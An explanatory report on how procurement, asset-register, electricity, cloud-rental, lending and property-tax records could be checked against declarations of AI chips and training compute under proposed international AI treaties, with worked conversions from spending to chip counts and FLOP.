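# Finance, procurement and asset records as evidence of falsified AI compute declarations

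## What a compute declaration says and how it can be false

A compute declaration is a formal statement in which a company or state tells a regulator or treaty body how many AI chips it holds, where they are, or how much computation it has done with them. Researchers who design international agreements on AI rely heavily on these declarations, because inspectors have to know which chips exist before they can check how they are used. No such agreement is in force. If one were, some members would have reason to lie, and the verifier (the national or international body that checks declarations) would want other evidence to compare with their declarations. Payment records are one possible source, because someone has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and the accountants, buyers and auditors who deal with those payments may have had no part in writing the declaration.

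### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. People count other AI chips in equivalents of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can share one job. In a training run, a developer uses a cluster to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on a body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests.

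Developers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform in a second. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same speed as one H100, so two chips of half that speed make one H100-equivalent. The quantities are related as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of running

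The word "compute" can mean the hardware or the operations it performs. A state can declare its hardware truthfully and still lie about the operations.

### What a treaty would have its members declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful worked example because it puts numbers on what a state would have to declare. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

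A state would have to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that it has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors monitor. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to report it, submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no report. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is therefore too slow to be of much use for a banned run. When they wrote, the ceiling was already below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from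 January 2025. They offer all these figures as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

The central document is a register in which each state would list its clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and the network links between them. Each state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Operators of the declared sites might also have to state what jobs their chips had run, and the verifier could rerun some of those jobs to check their account.

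For a register like this, companies and universities tell their own government what compute they hold, and the government reports to the treaty body. Either report can be false. The position of anyone in a finance department who notices a false report depends on whether their employer is deceiving the state or the state knows about the missing chips and is hiding them.

Other proposals set their limits higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

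| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval or licence for training above | Monitoring or licence for computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

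The conversions into H100s assume 16-bit arithmetic, in which one H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second. The choice of threshold affects how useful financial records could be. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which almost any finance department would notice, while a $500,000 purchase could go unnoticed among a large company's ordinary equipment orders.

The idea of a chip register predates all four of these texts. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had states notify an international organisation of the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them.

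### What companies declare under present law

The closest thing to a compute declaration now in force is a notification required by the European Union's AI Act. A developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers for breaches from 2 August 2026. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the computing resources, training time and energy used for the model, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The notification covers the model and the computation used to train it, but not how many chips the developer owns or where they are.

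The United States went further with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far dealt with matters other than a shared chip register, which is still a long way off. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments were discussing how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. An emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which officials discussed in September, was still not operating in mid-November 2026.

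### Four kinds of false declaration

A declaration is falsified only if its maker knows it is untrue. Some false declarations may be honest mistakes. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company that trained in 8-bit arithmetic and converted the total to 16-bit terms would report half the figure the treaty asks for, perhaps in good faith. There is no treaty practice from which to classify falsified declarations, but the contents of the proposed declarations suggest four kinds, each of which would conflict with a different kind of spending.

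The simplest way to falsify a compute declaration is to leave out chips. Suppose a company declares 8,000 chips in a hall that holds 10,000. Records of the hardware purchase would contradict the declaration. Accountants treat servers as capital expenditure, meaning spending on things that last several years, and enter them in a fixed-asset register, which lists long-lived property with its cost, date and location. The company could also pretend that it had scrapped the missing 2,000. If it really had, accountants would normally write the servers off and someone would cancel the maintenance contract, whereas chips that are still running keep costing money. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. When chips are smuggled, the manufacturer's sales records name the wrong buyer, although the final holder has still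 paid somebody.

Leaving out a whole site is more ambitious and involves many more kinds of payment, including land or rent, construction, transformers, cooling plant, a grid connection and monthly electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest that documents from data-centre suppliers could help to reveal hidden sites, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips. Such evidence is needed more for smaller sites, which are harder to find by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to conceal them. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from above.

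Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI, working largely from public sources, could place only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in identified facilities but could attribute 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to an owner. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of tracing ownership, because Epoch looked only for large and visible facilities. Still, it suggests that who bought the chips is easier to establish than where they went, and financial records describe purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that a small facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces of any kind, a limit that applies to paper evidence too.

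Understating the use of a declared cluster is the hardest lie to detect from financial records, because the chips and site are already registered and the owner has no new purchase to hide. The owner might say that the cluster spent the spring answering customers' requests when it was training a banned model, or might report one large run as several small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that any registry that records jobs only in outline is vulnerable to this splitting of runs. Electricity bills would expose an owner who had declared the cluster idle, but would be little help if the owner had declared inference. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could make training resemble inference in measurements of power draw, although the training would run perhaps 20% slower.

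Their preferred remedy is "compute accounting". The operator records every job, the verifier tests the records, and the operator shows that the hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. Some companies keep a similar financial record by charging computing time to the budgets of individual projects. A large charge to a project missing from the declaration would need explaining. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) briefly suggests that inspectors of AI developers compare declared projects with financial records. But internal charges exist only where a company chooses to make them, and the people running a secret project may be able to choose the project name under which its computing time is charged.

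Rented capacity is easy to overlook because the developer may never have owned a chip. A cloud company owns the cluster and may have declared it truthfully. The false report is then the developer's account of its own training, or a state's account of computation that its companies carry out abroad. The evidence is in the cloud bill, which accountants usually book as a running cost, so an investigator who read only the fixed-asset register would miss it. The cloud company records the same payment as income, so the verifier can also check its books if that company's government cooperates. Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals would make providers of computing power identify their customers.

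### The staff who handle the spending

In a large organisation, no single employee sees a purchase of AI servers from beginning to end. A procurement officer chooses the supplier, negotiates the contract and issues the purchase order, and so knows which model was ordered, how many were ordered and the delivery address. When the servers and invoice arrive, accounts payable staff check the invoice against the order and the delivery record, and pay it. They also pay recurring bills, such as those for electricity and cloud services. An asset accountant enters the servers in the fixed-asset register, spreads their cost over their years of use, and records when the company moves, sells or scraps them.

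Internal auditors are employees too, but they test whether other employees follow the rules, and they normally report to a committee of the board. They can request documents from any department, and they can enter a data hall and count machines. External auditors belong to an independent firm. They give an opinion, for shareholders and lenders, on whether the published accounts are fair as a whole, and they sample transactions instead of checking each one. A finance insider, meaning someone who works for the declaring organisation, can therefore be a procurement officer, an accountant, an asset manager or an internal auditor, but not an external auditor.

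The procurement officer is well placed to notice chips that never reach the register, and the accounts-payable clerk to notice an electricity bill for an address that the company says it does not use. But both would have to know what the company had declared, and they probably would not, which is a serious gap in the idea. Lawyers, compliance staff or the engineers who run the data centres would probably write the declaration, and a treaty register of chip locations is likely to be confidential. A clerk who approves an invoice for 2,000 servers sees nothing wrong with it without also seeing a declaration that omits those servers.

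### Finance in the proposals for verification

Writers on AI treaties have written little about this. Wasil and colleagues include "financial intelligence" among ten verification methods but describe it in only two sentences. Governments would track suspicious payments for important components of AI development, and banks might have to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to chip manufacturers and compare their data with customs records. As a precedent, they cite the reports of suspicious activity that American banks file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies as a means of evasion. They also concede that many purchases of AI hardware have innocent uses, that the monitoring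 may be disproportionately invasive, and that bank secrecy and a lack of cooperation between countries would limit it.

Scher and Thiergart are just as brief. They say that secret AI projects are expensive and might leave a money trail, suggest that intelligence agencies watch purchases of raw materials, chips and other components, and rate the method as highly feasible within a year. The only earlier work they cite for it is the paper by Wasil and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten find financial intelligence in only these two of the eight proposals, and because one cites the other, even that count overstates how much independent thought the subject has received. By comparison, seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, six include satellites and five include protection for whistleblowers.

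Their count leaves out some related ideas. It does not list Scher and colleagues under financial intelligence, although they propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and server makers, along with other financial information from distributors, and compare these with the declared clusters. Scher and colleagues expect even classified government programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

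These passages all describe evidence from outside the buyer, held by its bank or its supplier. A bank can see that a company paid a server maker $40 million, but it usually cannot see how many servers the company bought, which model they were, or which building they were for. A declaration covers those details, and the purchase order and asset register contain them. Scher and colleagues list people whom investigators might interview about a hidden data centre, including AI researchers, operators, hardware vendors, the technicians who install the cooling, "and many more", but they do not mention accountants or purchasing staff. Wasil and colleagues come closest to discussing such staff in a table at the end of their paper, where they say that whistleblowers could help to interpret complex transactions or reveal hidden financial structures.

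## The records left by buying chips, power and cloud capacity

In the earlier example, a company declares 8,000 chips in a hall that holds 10,000. Suppose it bought the 2,000 undeclared chips as 250 eight-chip servers, for about $62 million at 2025 prices. Its staff would normally create about ten records of those servers between the first request for money and the day the servers leave the building. Companies name these records differently and keep them in different detail, but the sequence is ordinary practice in large organisations. The claims about what each record could contradict in a declaration are inferences.

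### From the budget to the payment

The sequence starts with budget approval. An infrastructure manager writes a request that gives the purpose, total cost, site and expected date, and the finance director or the board approves it. The request may contain only a rough number of servers, and it has no serial numbers because the company has not chosen the machines yet. But it is one of the few financial documents that record why the company wants the chips. A request for capacity to train the next model would conflict with a declaration that the hall is used only to run models for customers. Companies sometimes cancel approved projects, so an approval does not prove a purchase.

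Next, someone in the infrastructure team sends the procurement department a requisition, an internal request to spend part of the approved money. It lists the server model, the quantity, the delivery site and the code of the project that will pay. Only the requester, the approving manager and the buyers normally see it. If the declaration omits the servers, the requisition shows who asked for them.

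The purchase order is the first of these records to leave the company. It goes to the supplier and lists the part number, quantity, unit price and delivery address. An order for 250 more servers than the company declared suggests that it left out chips, and an unfamiliar delivery address may point to an undeclared site. However, the quantity may not show how many chips were ordered. According to Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers*, suppliers now sell whole racks, each containing dozens of chips, for up to $3.5 million per rack. An order for 30 racks may therefore include one or two thousand chips, and a clerk who does not recognise the part number could mistake it for a small order.

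When servers arrive, warehouse or data-centre staff fill in a goods receipt with the date, place and number of items, and they often scan the serial numbers. This is usually the company's first record that ties a particular machine to a particular building, as a treaty register would, so it could contradict a false count or location. But the delivery address may be a warehouse or a rack assembler's workshop, and the finance department may never learn where the servers went next. Serial numbers don't prove location either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with serial-number stickers stood in for machines already smuggled to China.

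The supplier's invoice repeats the quantity and price, and may give separate billing and delivery addresses. Before paying, accounts payable staff do a three-way match, checking that the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice agree. The match protects the company from paying for goods it did not order or receive. It does not check the compute declaration, so an invoice for 250 undeclared servers would pass, but the matched records make the purchase hard to deny later. If the company claimed that 200 of the servers never arrived, it would have to explain why its warehouse recorded 250 and why it paid for them all.

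Both the company's treasury staff and its bank see the least detail in the payment itself, but the payment could still contradict a claim that the company had cancelled the order.

### From the asset register to disposal

The asset accountant normally holds the cost in an account for unfinished projects until the servers are ready to use, and then enters them in the fixed-asset register, often with their serial numbers. The register resembles a compute declaration more than any other financial record does, so it is the natural one to compare first. But its detail varies because accountants mainly need the correct total. They may enter all 250 servers on one line, or give the location as a subsidiary's head office. Engineers may also move servers without telling the finance department. Asset managers and internal auditors can usually see both the register and the engineers' inventory, so they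 are better placed than a payments clerk to notice differences between them.

Depreciation, the yearly charge for the servers' cost, would be $12.4 million if the company expected them to last five years. The charge would contradict a claim that the company had already scrapped the servers or had not yet installed them. It usually continues when servers are idle, so it is not evidence of use. After five years, the servers may still work but have no value left in the accounts, so an investigator who looked only at the balance sheet could overlook them.

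A company's risk manager gives its insurer a list of buildings with the value of the property in each, and a broker often sees the list too. A company that hid a data hall from the verifier might still want to insure it against fire, in which case the list would include an address missing from the declaration. Insurers may accept a total value per building, so the list is more useful for finding undeclared sites than for counting chips. Governments often bear such losses themselves instead of buying insurance, so there may be no policy for a government site.

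When a company disposes of chips, its asset accountant records any sale price, and a recycling firm may supply a certificate listing the chips' serial numbers. These records could contradict a false claim of scrapping, but a forged certificate could support one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* treats the destruction of chips as a point where a state could divert them, for example by reporting that it had melted chips it had kept. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or a treaty could require owners to store old chips until they were obsolete. A sale leaves better evidence than a recycling certificate because the buyer has its own purchase records.

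### Electricity

A large data centre needs a connection agreement long before its servers arrive. The developer asks the utility for a number of megawatts at a specific address by a specific date. Energy buyers, lawyers and the utility's planners see the agreement, which could expose an undeclared site while it is still under construction. Fortune (2025) reported that the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, was still working on the first power requests from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when xAI announced plans to expand there to a site that could house a million chips. A connection agreement shows how much power a customer may draw, and many customers draw less.

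The electricity supply contract sets the price and term, and sometimes the volume. The monthly bill gives the address, meter number, energy used and often the highest demand. The energy manager usually checks the bill.

Scher and colleagues put the power draw of one H100 at 700 watts. At that rate, the company's 8,000 declared chips would draw 5.6 megawatts, and its 2,000 hidden chips would draw as much as 1.4 megawatts more, before any power for cooling. An increase of a quarter is noticeable, but the company could attribute it to heavier use of the declared chips, unless they were already running near their limit. An electricity bill for a whole undeclared site would be much harder to explain. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and give it no rating for sites of 1,000 or fewer. They also expect states to share electricity data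 more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

Some companies with chips have no electricity bill of their own. A tenant in a shared data centre may pay the landlord for space and power together, and only the landlord deals with the utility. If the owner generates electricity on site, the evidence is in records of fuel and generator purchases.

### Rented and leased capacity

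A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company usually begins with a commitment contract, in which it promises to spend a minimum sum or reserves machines for a period of years. The cloud procurement team and lawyers see this contract, which may specify the type and number of servers, the region and the dates. Boardroom Alpha reproduces a loan document describing one such arrangement, an agreement of 7 March 2025 between OpenAI and the American cloud company CoreWeave. Separate order forms cover "bare metal" services, in which the customer rents whole physical machines, and the document ties the service mainly to particular Dell servers or to equipment that secures the loan.

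The usage report is the most informative of the rental records. It typically lists the type of machine, the hours and the region, often with a project label that the customer chose. Engineers and the staff who control cloud spending see these reports. A report of 1,000 chips rented for three months would be evidence against a declaration that the developer had done no large training run, although the chips might have been running models for customers. The invoice shows the charge, sometimes only as a single total, and goes to accounts payable. If the developer reserved the machines, it may pay the same amount whether they were busy or idle.

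Among other checks, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to customers. They rate these audits as more effective than checks of export documents, but more intrusive. Nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls.

If a company leases identified servers for more than a year, international and American accounting rules generally require it to record two items on its balance sheet. These are a "right-of-use asset", meaning the value of its right to use the servers, and a debt for the remaining payments. A cloud contract counts as a lease only if the customer controls identified machines. This means that the supplier cannot practically substitute others, and that the customer receives nearly all the benefit of the machines and directs their use. A contract for a dedicated cluster could meet this test.

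Ordinary cloud services are recorded as a running cost and do not appear as assets on the balance sheet. A promise to spend $1 billion on them over five years may appear only in the notes to the accounts, as part of a total for future commitments, with no chip count or location. Two developers with the same computing power can therefore have very different balance sheets.

### Records that other parties keep

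A counterpart record is another party's record of the same transaction, such as one kept by a supplier, lender, utility or tax office. It is usually stronger evidence than the company's own file. To falsify it, the company has to deceive the other party or persuade it to help, and that party may lose money if the record is wrong. A supplier wants payment for every server it delivered, and a lender wants to know that the chips securing its loan exist. This protection disappears when the supplier helps with the falsification, and it is much weaker when one government controls the buyer, the bank and the utility.

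Among counterpart records, Scher and colleagues develop sales records furthest. The sellers they list include Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, start-ups such as Cerebras, and server builders such as Dell and Lenovo. A country's own authorities would see the complete records, while foreign inspectors could check samples. For finding clusters within a country, they rate this tracking as very useful at 1,000 or more H100-equivalents but unreliable at 100 or fewer. For checks by other countries, they rate it as very useful even at 16, which seems optimistic given how companies resell chips.

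Avellar and Grunewald point out that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, but others buy from server builders or from resellers, many of them small firms scattered around the world. Nvidia's own sales records may therefore stop several owners before the final user. Avellar and Grunewald think it would be impossible to follow every chip and instead propose tracing a random sample through purchase orders, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate even this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind other companies. Export filings are also limited because they add up past shipments and do not show what a site holds today.

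Lenders can have a much more exact record. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated 15 May, allows a subsidiary to borrow up to $3.1 billion, mainly to buy computing equipment, which then secures the loan. CoreWeave created the subsidiary for a limited purpose, a common and lawful arrangement. Before each draw on the loan after the first, the subsidiary must produce purchase orders. Within 60 days of each draw, it must give the lenders the serial numbers of the server racks it bought with the money. If it receives a list of the chips' serial numbers, it must make reasonable efforts to pass that on too.

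The lenders also receive proof of insurance, copies of the data-centre leases, monthly reports on construction and installation, and quarterly operating reports. Their agent can have people inspect the property and the financial records. The subsidiary may dispose of worn-out equipment in the ordinary course of business, but this permission does not cover the chip servers. It can be put in default if it makes a materially false statement and does not correct it in time. The lenders therefore hold much of the information a treaty register would require about racks bought with this loan, although the published agreement includes neither the serial numbers nor the customers' names. In August, CoreWeave (2026) announced another loan, of $2.6 billion, for AI infrastructure.

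A borrower has reason to overstate its chip count to a lender and, if it is cheating, to understate it to a verifier. If the lender's list of chips pledged as security is longer than the declaration, the company may have deceived either the lender or the verifier. Serial numbers and a site visit would help settle which. No such list exists when a developer pays cash or borrows on its general credit without pledging chips.

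Many American local governments tax business equipment as well as land, so a company may pay less tax if it reports less equipment. A low property-tax filing therefore does little to confirm a low compute declaration. But a filing that shows more equipment than the declaration is strong evidence that the declaration is too low, because few companies would choose to pay tax on servers they did not have.

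For *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment*, Mathews (2025) used a public-records request to obtain an agreement that the development agency of Fulton County, Georgia, had completed on 26 December 2024. It gave xAI and the social network X a property-tax discount, worth an estimated $10.1 million, on $700 million of equipment they had already bought for a data centre in Atlanta. The agreement links the purchase to a specific building, which a search for data centres owned by X would have missed because X leased its space there from another company.

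The tax figures for xAI's Memphis sites are harder to interpret. The company and the local chamber of commerce said it had invested $12 billion in the first site. The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* (2025) put the expected city and county bill at more than $30 million, well below what a $12 billion investment could have produced. The gap does not prove that anyone made a false statement, because taxable value can lawfully differ from purchase price. In an example from Kroll, which advises on such valuations, the owner deducts 40% of the price by arguing that it paid partly for software and services. An investigator who took the taxed value as the full cost would underestimate the hardware by 40%.

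Changes in a company's property tax over time may be more useful than the amount in any one year. According to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*, xAI paid about $12.5 million in county property tax for 2025, and in March 2026 the assessor's office projected almost $28 million as a second data centre was added to the tax rolls. An increase like that would be a good reason to ask whether the company had declared a new site.

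### What spending does not reveal

None of these records can show which model the chips trained. A budget request or project label may name a model, but that name may be false. In the Atlanta case, the documents gave the purpose as developing and training AI products for X. The head of the development agency said that xAI had mentioned training its Grok model there, but that the plans could change. Mathews could not establish whether X and xAI would share the machines or run them separately.

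Financial records do not measure how intensively anyone used a chip. The purchase price, depreciation and insurance value are the same for a busy chip and an idle one. Electricity bills and cloud usage reports are better evidence of use, but a bill for a whole building includes the electricity used by everything else in it, and rented hours include time when a chip is idle. A verifier would need technical records from the cluster itself to learn what the chips computed.

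| Record | Main holders | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request and requisition | Buyer | Purpose, planned cost and site, who asked | Whether the purchase went ahead |
| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer and supplier | Model, quantity, price, delivery address | Later moves and resale |
| Goods receipt | Buyer's warehouse or data centre | Date and place of arrival, often serial numbers | Final location, if the servers move on |
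| Fixed-asset register | Buyer | Cost, date, location, disposal | Rented chips, and single machines entered as a batch |
| Insurance list | Buyer, broker and insurer | Value in each building | Number of chips, uninsured sites |
| Connection agreement and electricity bill | Site operator and utility | Address, power available, energy used | Small clusters, purpose of the computation |
| Cloud contract, usage report and invoice | Customer and cloud company | Machines reserved, hours, region, cost | Work done during those hours |
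| Sales records | Chip maker, server builder or distributor | First buyer, model, quantity | Final user after resale |
| Loan records | Borrower and lender | Racks securing the loan, often by serial number | Chips bought without such a loan |
| Property-tax filing | Owner and tax office | Taxable value and location of equipment | Number of chips, full purchase price |

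## Estimating compute from spending

Several of these records show only a sum of money, while compute declarations state a number of chips. For example, the general ledger, the master record of an organisation's transactions sorted by account, may hold only a total dollar amount for AI servers. Comparing that total with a declaration requires converting dollars into chips, and the result depends heavily on the assumed price per chip.

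### The formulas

For chips that a developer owns, the conversion takes two new formulas and the one already given for total FLOP:

chips = server spending ÷ installed cost per chip

average power = chips × power per chip

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of running

Server spending is what the developer has paid for the AI servers it still holds. Installed cost per chip is the price of one chip plus its share of the cost of the server, the network and the installation work. Power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server's other parts and, if the electricity meter covers the whole building, by cooling. Peak speed is the chip's speed in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of peak speed in use, which is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

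Rented chips need a different first step:

chip-hours = rental bill ÷ price per chip-hour

One chip running for a day uses 24 chip-hours. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 gives the chip-seconds for the FLOP formula.

The cost and power figures have to use the same unit as the declaration. If the declaration is in H100-equivalents, the investigator needs the cost and power per H100-equivalent, which for a newer chip are much lower than those of the chip itself.

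### Prices and power draw

Published chip prices differ in what they include. The prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, leave out servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI notes that Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by August 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so Google was paying roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent. A complete rack costs more, about $19,000 per H100-equivalent if the $3.5 million rack that Kroll describes holds 72 GB200s.

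Whole sites cost even more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion and its capacity at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Newer chips also provide more compute per dollar. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent would fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $20,000 in 2026.

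| Price | What it covers | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's GB200 orders, 2024 | Chips | about $15,000 |
| Kroll's top rack price, if the rack holds 72 GB200s | Complete rack | about $19,000 |
| AI 2027's forecast for 2026 | Purchase and running costs | $20,000 |
| Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025 | H100s | about $31,000 |
| New Carlisle | Whole site | $50,000 |

Power figures vary for the same reason. The 700 watts that Scher and colleagues use is for the H100 chip alone. Epoch AI includes each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, which brings an H100 to about 1,450 watts and a GB200 to about 2,090 watts. The GB200 figure is equivalent to only about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. For the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025, the average was a little over 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other building loads add to these figures,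 and New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts come to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. A large customer with a multi-year contract would probably pay less, and Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2024 assumes between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour.

### A worked example

The prices in this example are illustrative. A developer declares 20,000 H100-equivalents, but its ledger shows $2.4 billion of AI servers. At $40,000 per installed chip, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent, that money would buy 60,000 chips. It would buy 80,000 at $30,000 each, or 48,000 at $50,000. The declaration could be complete only if the developer had paid $120,000 per chip, more than twice the cost per H100-equivalent at New Carlisle with the building included. The assumed prices are high for servers bought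 in 2026, which favors the developer by lowering the estimated number of chips. At $20,000 per chip, the same money would buy 120,000.

Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on server prices. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 60,000 chips running all year would draw 60 megawatts and use 525,600 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $31.5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. The declared 20,000 chips would draw 20 megawatts and cost $10.5 million. The megawatt-hours on the bill, if available, are a better measure than the cost because electricity prices vary by location. The two chip counts would imply different power draws even under unfavourable assumptions. At New Carlisle's 1.6 kilowatts per chip, 20,000 chips would draw 32 megawatts, while 60,000 chips at 700 watts each, with nothing added for servers or cooling, would draw 42 megawatts.

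Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into FLOP, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported economic growth and suspected the growth figures were exaggerated.

At the middle price, 40,000 chips are missing from the declaration. Suppose they train a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the calculation is:

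40,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 120 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which these chips would pass in less than 18 hours. It also exceeds the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but not those proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If utilisation were 30% or 50%, the total would be 0.9 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would still exceed the same limits and fall below the Grok 4 estimate.

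The developer could instead rent the 40,000 chips for those 90 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, this would cost about $216 million, compared with $1.6 billion to buy them, and the ledger's total for servers would not include the rental bill.

### Sources of error

Some errors make the estimate of compute too low. A large buyer may get a discount and so receive more chips for the same money. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that the largest cloud companies pay Nvidia less than the average customer does. The estimate will also be too low if the investigator uses an H100's price but the developer bought a newer generation of chip. $2.4 billion spent on the 72-chip racks described above would buy about 49,000 chips with the combined speed of 125,000 H100s. Neither error would explain why a developer declared only 20,000 chips.

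Other spending in the same account is a more serious problem, because it can make an honest developer look dishonest. Networking equipment, transformers and buildings may all be recorded under a heading such as "AI infrastructure". At $40,000 per chip, the declaration in the example could be true only if $1.6 billion of the $2.4 billion was for something other than installed servers. That would be surprising if the account covered only servers, but quite possible if it covered all capital expenditure. Epoch AI inferred from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales to each customer that Nvidia hardware made up about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capital expenditure in 2024. An investigator who treated all capital expenditure as spending on AI servers could therefore overstate the hardware about threefold, as large a gap as the one in the example.

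The mix also differs between companies. Much of Amazon's capital expenditure goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle has said that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on computing equipment, because it leases its data centres. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays suppliers such as Broadcom to make them, so Nvidia's prices are a poor guide to what it bought. An outsider usually can't separate these items using only the published accounts, though an asset accountant can.

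Prepayments also inflate the estimate, because a buyer may pay a deposit months before any server arrives. Accountants normally record such a deposit separately from equipment in use, but an investigator who adds up bank payments would count the chips too early. Some of the GB200 orders that large companies placed in 2024 were late or never filled because the racks overheated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a cluster can take weeks or months to install even after delivery. If a treaty counted only installed chips, the spending estimate would therefore exceed even an accurate declaration in any quarter when a developer was expanding.

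Idle time doesn't affect the estimate of how many chips a developer bought, but it can make the estimate of how much computation they performed far too high. If the 40,000 chips sat idle for half of the 90 days, they would perform half as many operations as they would running the whole time.

### Which mismatches are large enough

An investigator who knows only that the price per chip was between $30,000 and $50,000 cannot rule out any declaration that implies a price in that range. Suppose a developer paid $30,000 each for 10,000 chips. It could declare 6,000 and claim to have paid $50,000 each, which would also match the $300 million in its ledger. Checking a declaration against total spending can therefore miss the omission of up to 40% of the chips. In the earlier example, the company that declares 8,000 of its 10,000 chips could explain the whole difference by claiming to have paid about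 $39,000 per chip instead of $31,000.

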